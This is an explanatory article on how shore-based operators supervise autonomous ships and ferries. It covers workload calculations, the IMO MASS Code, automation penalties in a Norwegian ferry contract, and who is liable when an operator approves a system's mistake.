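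In *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the project's technical coordinator, explains how the centre would work. While the ships run normally, the operators see only the most critical information. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts them and rearranges the screens to show that ship in detail. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over responsibility.

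Kongsberg Maritime, a partner in the project, had already planned something similar for ship's engineers. MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore* (2024) describes a workstation that keeps an "aggregated view" of three vessels on the screen and switches to a "high attention mode" when one of them needs help.

This is the backup role extended to a fleet. It takes less of the operator's attention, but someone who has seen only a few status indicators for hours knows less about a ship than someone who visited it 40 minutes ago. The second crew may know even less, because they have been watching other ships. The time they need to get oriented counts towards the maximum response time. The owner also has to pay for enough people to keep some free.

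### Counting requests

A simple calculation gives a first idea of the workload:

share of time busy = vessels × requests per vessel per hour × hours per request

Suppose a ferry starts a crossing every 45 minutes and waits for the operator's consent at each of the three safe waiting places suggested earlier. The operator then receives four requests an hour from that ferry. With six such ferries and two minutes per request, requests take up 6 × 4 × 2/60, or 80%, of the operator's time. These inputs and the others below are illustrative.

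Requests can overlap even when the operator is busy only 80% of the time. If they arrive at random, the other five ferries send an average of 5 × 4 × 2/60, or 0.67, requests while the operator answers one. The chance that at least one arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−0.67), or about 49%. The standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of four minutes before the operator starts on a request. Three such waits would add 12 minutes to every crossing, which few ferry timetables could absorb.

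With one request an hour from each vessel, the operator is busy only 20% of the time, the chance of an overlap falls to about 15%, and the average wait is 15 seconds.

Under approval by veto, the vessel carries out its proposed manoeuvre when a countdown ends unless the operator objects. If the countdown lasts five minutes and a proper check takes two, the operator has to start within three minutes. An operator who took the requests in order would start too late for about 45% of them at four requests an hour per vessel, but for fewer than 1% at one an hour. Skipping expired requests would reduce the backlog, but the vessels would still have carried out those manoeuvres unchecked. An operator too overloaded to check requests in time is in effect a backup, although nobody chose that arrangement.

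An owner can stagger the timetable so that routine requests overlap less, but this won't help with requests caused by encounters with other vessels. Faster answers also help. At 30 seconds per answer, an operator with six ferries and four requests an hour from each is busy only 20% of the time. But the operator may be quick because they know the crossing well or because they have stopped checking, and the calculation gives the same result in either case.

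### A second call during the first

A backup operator gets fewer requests, but each takes longer. Suppose each of six ships calls once every ten hours and needs 20 minutes of the operator's time:

| Six vessels, illustrative inputs | Requests per vessel per hour | Minutes per request | Share of time busy | Chance that another vessel asks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, frequent requests | 4 | 2 | 80% | 49% |
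| Approval, occasional requests | 1 | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Backup role | 0.1 | 20 | 20% | 15% |

The last two rows have the same workload and the same chance of an overlap, but the waits differ. If a vessel requests help while the operator is answering another vessel's request, it waits one minute on average in the approval case and ten minutes in the backup case. Even in the open-ocean encounter that left 14 minutes between detection and the response deadline, a ten-minute wait would use most of that time, and a 20-minute wait would be too long.

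Fjørtoft and Rødseth give an example figure of under 120 seconds for an operator ashore who is busy with other tasks. This assumes that the operator can drop those tasks, which someone steering another ship out of danger cannot do. One backup operator can therefore look after six ships only if somebody else can take over when a second ship needs help.

With the inputs in the table, five operators would pass four or five calls to Rødseth's relief operator in a ten-hour shift, or about an hour and a half of work. One relief operator for 30 ships looks sufficient if the ships' problems are independent. However, fog can affect every ferry on a fjord at once, and a failed communication link or a software fault can affect the whole fleet. A centre has to plan for these events separately, for example by limiting how many vessels may sail in fog.

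The calculation also leaves out the time an operator needs to notice a request and understand the situation. In simulations of drone control, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even when operators had only a veto, which should have reduced the waiting, the number fell by 36%. Reductions of that size would cut the number of ships from six to two or four, though operators have more time with ships than with drones.

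Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact* that busier operators left unmanned vehicles waiting longer for attention, so the real average wait at 80% would probably exceed four minutes.

### Half an hour at the joystick

An operator who is steering one vessel by hand cannot watch the others. Half an hour of scheduled manual practice takes up only 5% of a ten-hour shift, but someone else has to look after the operator's other five vessels during that time. If each of the five sends an average of one request an hour, there is a 92% chance of at least one request during the half hour.

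A colleague who took on those five vessels as well as their own six would be busy 37% of the time if each vessel generated one two-minute request an hour. At four requests an hour per vessel, they would have to be busy 147% of the time, which is impossible. Scheduled manual control suits a centre whose operators have time to spare, and it is hard to add where the owner has already assigned each operator as many vessels as they can handle.

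The relief operator could cover for operators while they practise instead. Five operators practising for half an hour each would need two and a half hours of cover per shift, or five hours if a second operator watches each session. The relief operator could not take second calls during those hours. The centre can at least choose quiet periods for practice, which it can't do for real takeovers.

An operator with more vessels can also get more practice. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, MUNIN's tests of precise remote manoeuvring failed mainly because the operators were not familiar with how the ship handled. An operator may need to learn this only once for six sister ships, but could need regular practice on each of six different ships. A fleet of identical vessels on similar routes therefore suits both the owner's budget and the operator's training.

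### Switching between ferries

Man and Persson studied electric and hybrid Ro-Ro ferries, which vehicles drive on and off. They visited ferries and shore centres in the Nordic countries and gathered the views of 44 maritime professionals, 27 with navigational backgrounds and 17 with engineering or technical ones. One participant envisaged two navigators and one engineer supervising four to six vessels, or two to three vessels per navigator, well below MUNIN's six.

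Participants expected frequent switching between vessels to be tiring, because each has its own route, traffic, battery level and alarms. Experts and experienced mariners also warned of a "carryover effect", in which the operator transfers assumptions about one vessel to another. For example, an operator who switches from a ferry with an almost full battery might approve a detour for the next ferry without noticing that its battery is low. This mistake would not show up in the workload calculation or a takeover time, because the operator would have answered promptly.

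The equipment can add to the confusion. One centre had up to 13 screens at a workstation, and its systems worked in different ways. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. If the same proportion of an onshore operator's alarms were false, eliminating them would nearly halve the number to answer. An owner who wants to add vessels might gain more from better sensors than from asking operators to work faster.

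Under one centre's existing rule, when a vessel needs an operator's full attention, a backup operator temporarily takes over monitoring the rest of the fleet. Participants thought this arrangement could become fragile with more vessels. But it lets the backup operator get to know the other vessels while nothing is wrong with them, which is an advantage over waiting for a second problem before involving another crew.

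The study mostly records people's expectations, since many of these centres are still being developed. Simulator studies support the concern about workload, but none establishes a safe number of vessels. In the Trondheim experiment, operators performed worse with three ferries than with one. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) also found a higher workload with three ships. *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (Kari, Gausdal and Steinert) recorded brain activity and found that stress changed significantly as the number of ships rose, but it had only three participants.

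Eye-tracking data suggest how operators might miss a second problem while focused on the first. Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, asked eight experienced navigators and traffic operators to watch a 12-minute recorded simulation of three cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord. Participants could say what they would do but could not intervene. When a leisure boat came onto a collision course with one ship, five of the six participants with usable data concentrated their gaze around those two vessels. About a minute after that encounter, another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots.

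### What operators have done so far

In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. Most centres still had one operator per vessel. Six months later, Gilissen (2026) wrote in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* that the industry was only "beginning to see" operators oversee several vessels at once.

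The closest working example is a centre in Horten, Norway, run by Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping company Wilhelmsen. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the centre got approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025, moved to two vessels per operator in October and began a three-vessel trial in February 2026. The three vessels are the *Yara Birkeland* and the two ASKO ferries, *Marit* and *Therese*. According to SINTEF, one chief engineer ashore was overseeing all three by June 2026.

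However, only the engineer's job has moved off the ships. The navigators and captains are still on board, and the technician on the first three-vessel shift said dialogue with the crew made the arrangement work. This is good evidence that one person can supervise the machinery of three ships when a crew is on board to help, but it doesn't show that one person can keep three uncrewed ships from colliding with other traffic.

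SEAMLESS also held a demonstration on the Oslo fjord in May and June 2026. SINTEF says the demonstration proved that several vessels can be managed as one fleet in real conditions, but gives no figures for how quickly or how well the operators responded. ALICE's *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026) describes visitors watching the centre interact with autonomous vessels, but doesn't say how many vessels each operator supervised. A more convincing trial would run over ordinary shifts, include simultaneous problems on two vessels, and measure what happens to both.

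## What the rules and contracts reward

Massterly's centre in Horten supervises ships whose captains are still on board. Whether those captains can move ashore depends partly on safety rules. On a publicly funded ferry, the contract also matters, because it can make an operator's decision to take control expensive for the company.

### One master per ship

The IMO invited governments to apply its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, so its provisions describe what owners "should" do. It covers only cargo ships, not ferries such as the *Korsvika* and the *Estelle*.

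Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, however much of the work the system does. Several masters can share a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment. The master may work ashore only if nobody is on board, so an owner who keeps even two technicians on a ship must also keep a master there. When command passes to a shore centre, the incoming master needs enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship before taking responsibility.

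The master and the remote operators should be able to override the navigation system with controls that are simple, work immediately and are independent of that system. A joystick that sends its commands through the computer that plans the route would probably not be independent.

Operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over", and they should get "ample time" to understand the situation first. These provisions are hard to reconcile for a backup operator, because someone busy with another ship is not strictly prepared but could become so with enough warning. The Code gives no figure for ample time, so an owner would presumably have to convince the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, that the response deadline is longer than the operator's maximum response time. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at a marine engineers' institute, thinks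 producing evidence that such goals are met may be harder than writing them, as he explains in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*.

### What the master has to approve

The Code calls for approval by consent only for the voyage plan. The navigation system should not be able to use a plan, or any change to it, until the master has checked and approved it. For collision avoidance, the system should act in good time and follow the COLREGs, but the owner can decide whether to require an operator's consent, give the operator a veto, or do neither.

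The two overlap because a turn to avoid another ship takes the vessel off its planned route. The system should stay within predefined deviation limits and alert the master when it has to leave the plan. In the earlier head-on encounter at 12 knots, turning at 4 miles takes the ship about a mile off its track. If the limit is two miles, the ship can make this turn without involving the master, but if it is half a mile, the system has to alert the master and may need a changed plan, which requires approval. It cannot safely wait for that approval with another ship ahead, so the sensible reading is that it turns first and then requests approval for the route back. An owner who sets wide limits therefore makes the master a backup for most encounters, while narrow limits involve the master in many of them.

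Scheduled manual control is optional, because the Code sets no interval for steering by hand. Remote operators need at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training, STCW, requires on board. They also need training in remote operation, proof that they can do the job and, where appropriate, emergency drills. When an operator renews a certificate, a flag state may accept remote work in place of sea service, and none of that work has to be manual. The owner should design watch duties to keep operators attentive, which is a reason to schedule some manual practice but does not require it.

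| Arrangement | Position under the MASS Code |
|---|---|
| Backup role | Permitted if operators are prepared to take over and have ample time |
| Approval by consent | Expected for the voyage plan and its changes, optional for avoiding collisions |
| Approval by veto | Optional, but operators should always have a means of override |
| Scheduled manual control | Optional, with training and drills but no set interval for manual practice |

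The Code does not limit the number of ships per operator either. Each ship controlled from a centre needs its own manning document. A centre with several ships also needs a common plan for its watches, and every flag state involved must approve that plan. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

Papers based on earlier drafts of the MASS Code may be out of date on the human role. In March 2025, Germany and co-sponsors' *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) offered new text and a new structure for that chapter. Negotiators settled the provisions on manning, training and watchkeeping only in October 2025, according to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies. Those provisions were then in chapter 15 and are now in chapter 14. The adopted text keeps all the provisions that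 Christensen and colleagues took from the draft, on fallback states, notifying the operator and immediate override.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the mandatory code is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. In December 2026, a working group was due to start planning how to gather experience, and work on the mandatory code is to continue in 2028. That leaves about three and a half years between the start of planning and adoption to find out whether the mandatory code should include a minimum amount of manual practice.

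### A ferry contract with automation targets

The Lavik–Oppedal ferry crosses the Sognefjord in western Norway. The route is 5.6 kilometres long and takes 20 minutes, according to Clean Shipping International. The ferry company Fjord1 (2024) announced a contract to run it with four vessels from 2026 to 2034. The contract includes automating 23 functions, with fully automated solutions on all four ferries from 2027. Statens vegvesen's *Markedsoversikt for ferje per 1 januar 2024* (2024) gave 1 September 2026 as the planned start of service. Shippax's *Fjord1 signed newbuild contract with Tersan Shipyard for four autonomously operated ferries* reported that automatic crossing and docking would follow in 2027.

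Statens vegvesen, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, buys the ferry service. In its invitation to a supplier conference, *Program for dialogkonferanse 29.09.2021* (2021), it wanted to learn which innovations the market would deliver unaided and which would need its help, for example through tender requirements, shared risk or the form of the contract. Its tender rules, *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik* (2024), describe the new requirements as a possible catalyst for new technology and new ways of running ferries.

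Price counted for 60 of the 100 points in the tender, automation for 30 and feasibility for 10. The automation points were divided as follows:

| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Navigation, including automatic docking and crossing | 10 |
| Technical functions on the vessel | 10 |
| Loading and unloading | 5 |
| Evacuation and firefighting | 5 |

The best bid in each area got full points. A bidder whose navigation automation scored 20% below the best lost two points, as did a bidder whose price was about 3% above the lowest. Better automation could therefore justify a somewhat higher price.

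The administration's judgement determined three-quarters of each automation score. Its criteria included the degree of automation (with as little human intervention as possible), the robustness of the solutions and the capabilities of the control centre. They did not include how operators would keep their skills or how well they could take over. Safety documents, such as an early hazard study, counted towards the ten points for feasibility.

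The remaining quarter came from a form in which bidders committed to having particular functions in operation on each ferry by 1 January of a given year. Breaking these commitments leads to penalties under the contract.

Ocean Autonomy reports that the company may have to pay up to NOK 240 million if it misses its automation targets, and that it must log every manual override. From 2027, at least 10% of departures must take place without human intervention, as must all departures on five consecutive days. By 2034, the targets rise to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days.

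### Does pressing a button count?

How much the operator can do under these targets depends on what counts as "human intervention". The scoring criteria in the tender rules do not define the term, and the rules refer to a separate annex on penalties for automation. Ocean Autonomy's account does not make clear whether approving a proposal or doing planned practice counts.

The MASS Code, which does not apply to this ferry, defines a process as autonomous if it can determine what to do, including making decisions, "without human intervention". If the ferry contract used the term in the same way, a crossing on which the operator consented to a manoeuvre would probably count as one with intervention, while a crossing on which the operator had a veto and did not use it would probably count as automatic. The company would then have a financial reason to give the operator a veto rather than require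 consent, even at the quay, where waiting for an answer is safe.

If "intervention" includes pressing "AUTO DOCK", a ferry that worked like the *Korsvika* could never make a qualifying crossing. If it means only taking over the steering, operators could approve as many proposals as the owner wanted, but each practice crossing would still use up part of the allowance unless the contract exempted it.

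### What the targets leave for practice

Suppose a crossing steered by hand for practice counts as an intervention. The example ferry used earlier makes 24 crossings a day, or 720 in a 30-day month. It illustrates how the two targets work but is not a model of the Lavik–Oppedal timetable.

| Per month, at the 2034 target | Crossings |
|---|---|
| Must be free of intervention | 576 |
| May include intervention | 144 |
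| Left for other interventions if each operator steers twice a shift | 24 |
| Left for other interventions if each operator steers once a month | 136 |

The 80% target allows even the generous practice schedule, although that schedule would leave only 24 crossings a month on which anybody could take over for another reason. One manual crossing per operator per month would leave plenty. The 2027 target of 10% hardly restricts practice.

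The 20 consecutive days are a bigger obstacle. If they apply to every crossing, nobody can practise on the live ferry during that time. An operator who works 15 days on and 15 off, and whose working days all fall within the 20, would go 45 days without steering the ferry. Operators could still practise steering in a simulator and do the lookout exercise described earlier.

Completing 20 days without an intervention also requires a far more reliable system than meeting the 80% target does. The example ferry makes 480 crossings in that time. Suppose an operator has to intervene on one crossing in 100, at random. The ferry easily meets the 80% target, but its chance of completing any given 20 days without an intervention is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%. For an even chance, the rate would have to fall to about one intervention in 700 crossings. The five days required from 2027 include 120 crossings,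 and at one intervention in 100 the chance of completing them is about 30%.

Interventions probably cluster in bad weather and heavy traffic, so the company can try for a run without interventions in a calm period. It may also have many attempts, depending on how the contract counts the days. But the longer a run lasts, the more progress an intervention loses. An operator who takes control on the second day sets the company back very little, while one who does so on the nineteenth ends a run that the company may have waited months for.

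### Why a captain might hesitate

This kind of pressure worries Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who surveyed Norwegian officers' trust in automation, and Ole Andreas Alsos, who worked on the Trondheim experiment. Both told Ocean Autonomy that crews will act when the danger is clear. Aalberg is concerned that in uncertain situations, "sanctions may raise the threshold for taking control". Alsos thinks logging every intervention and linking it to penalties will inevitably affect how operators think and act. He also wants operators to regularly practise taking over.

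A penalty for taking over would matter most when the operator is unsure whether the system is wrong. Suppose that failing to intervene when the system is wrong causes damage of NOK 1 million, and that a needless takeover costs NOK 10,000 in delay. The operator should then take over if the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 1%. If each takeover also adds NOK 40,000 in expected penalties, the threshold rises to 5%. An operator who is 90% sure of a problem still takes over, but one who puts the chance at 3% now leaves the system alone. These amounts are invented, and captains don't make this calculation on the bridge, but a manager's reaction to the previous month's log could have a similar effect.

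Robin took over on the *Korsvika* to keep passengers from falling, and interventions like this might be lost. If Robin had left the automation on, most crossings would probably have ended with nothing worse than some discomfort, and the log would have recorded a successful automatic voyage.

Aalberg has seen ferry contracts affect crews in other ways. They already include strict demands on punctuality and emissions, and crews sometimes speed up slightly to keep to the timetable. He attributes this to the system the crews work in, though people often call it human error. This supports the concern about penalties, although speeding up slightly is a different decision from taking over. The automation targets apply only from 2027, so nobody can yet have measured whether crews at Lavik–Oppedal hesitate to take over.

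The Roads Administration has good reason to impose some penalties. Automation earned bidders up to 30 points, and without penalties a company could promise full automation, win the contract and then let its crews steer as before. Having the equipment does not guarantee its use, since the *Korsvika*'s crew used automatic docking on only 50–70% of voyages. The targets also start low and never require every departure to be automatic. The company must still get safety approval from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and its classification society.

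The administration could add that some interventions are mistakes, like the needless overrides in the Norwegian fjord simulation. Crews might avoid some of these mistakes by thinking a little longer before taking over.

However, a penalty based on the number of interventions discourages good interventions as well as bad ones. The number is also a poor measure of the technology, because a company can lower it either by improving the system or by having its crews tolerate more of the system's mistakes.

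The administration could keep its targets and remove most of this problem by changing what it counts. It could exempt planned practice and any takeover that the operator recorded as a safety decision. Someone independent of both the company and the administration could review a sample of those records to prevent abuse. The contract could also count how often the system had to request help, since that reflects the quality of the automation more directly than the captain's caution does. The supplier could still use the override log to find what to fix, by looking for places where takeovers are frequent.

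### Who answers for an approved mistake?

Suppose a cargo ship's system makes the earlier mistake about the tug and barge, and the ship hits the towline. Under the MASS Code, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship whether an operator approved the manoeuvre, failed to veto it or never saw it. That establishes who was in charge, but not who was at fault or who should pay. The remote operator who answered the request may not be the master. The Code also calls for software to be traceable to the companies that developed, deployed or operated it, but it doesn't divide liability among them.

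In the opinion piece *The MASS Code*, Ramidi warns that investigations may turn into disputes over contracts and the boundaries between systems. The master, the remote operator, the ship manager and several suppliers may all have influenced the outcome. Ramidi wants each company to set out in advance who may change the voyage plan, override the automation, declare a communications emergency or authorise operation with degraded equipment. A company whose operators approve the system's intentions should also specify who answers each kind of proposal and who is responsible if nobody does.

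The three arrangements leave different evidence after such an accident. With a backup operator, the log records that the system chose the gap and raised no alarm. Under consent, it records that a named person accepted the manoeuvre. Under a veto, it records only that the countdown ended without an objection, although an investigator may treat this as agreement. Alsos says the maritime sector tends to hold the captain responsible even when technology or the organisation contributed, and a recorded approval would make it easier to do so.

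The earlier example of 1,000 proposals shows how approval can shift blame more than it reduces risk. The system's bad manoeuvres fall from ten to four, but an operator has now approved each of those four and can be blamed for it. A supplier could truthfully claim that its system had never carried out a bad manoeuvre without human consent, but this would hide the system's ten bad proposals.

An operator had real control if they could reasonably have refused the system's proposal. That required enough time, evidence that did not come from the same software as the proposal, a safer manoeuvre to choose instead, and an employer who would not punish them for choosing it. An operator who approves a familiar docking while a camera clearly shows a kayak beside the quay has all of these, so it is fair to hold them partly responsible. When an operator has three ships, twenty seconds and only a display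 that repeats the software's mistake about the tug, they have very little control, and asking for their approval mainly gives investigators someone to blame.

To tell such cases apart, investigators need to know more than which button the operator pressed. The MASS Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including automated decisions, and for owners to keep them for at least 30 days. For approvals, the log should also include what was on the operator's screen, when the request appeared and how many others were waiting. If operators usually have ten seconds for a check that takes two minutes, the company can then see from the log, before any accident, that their approval is not a safeguard.
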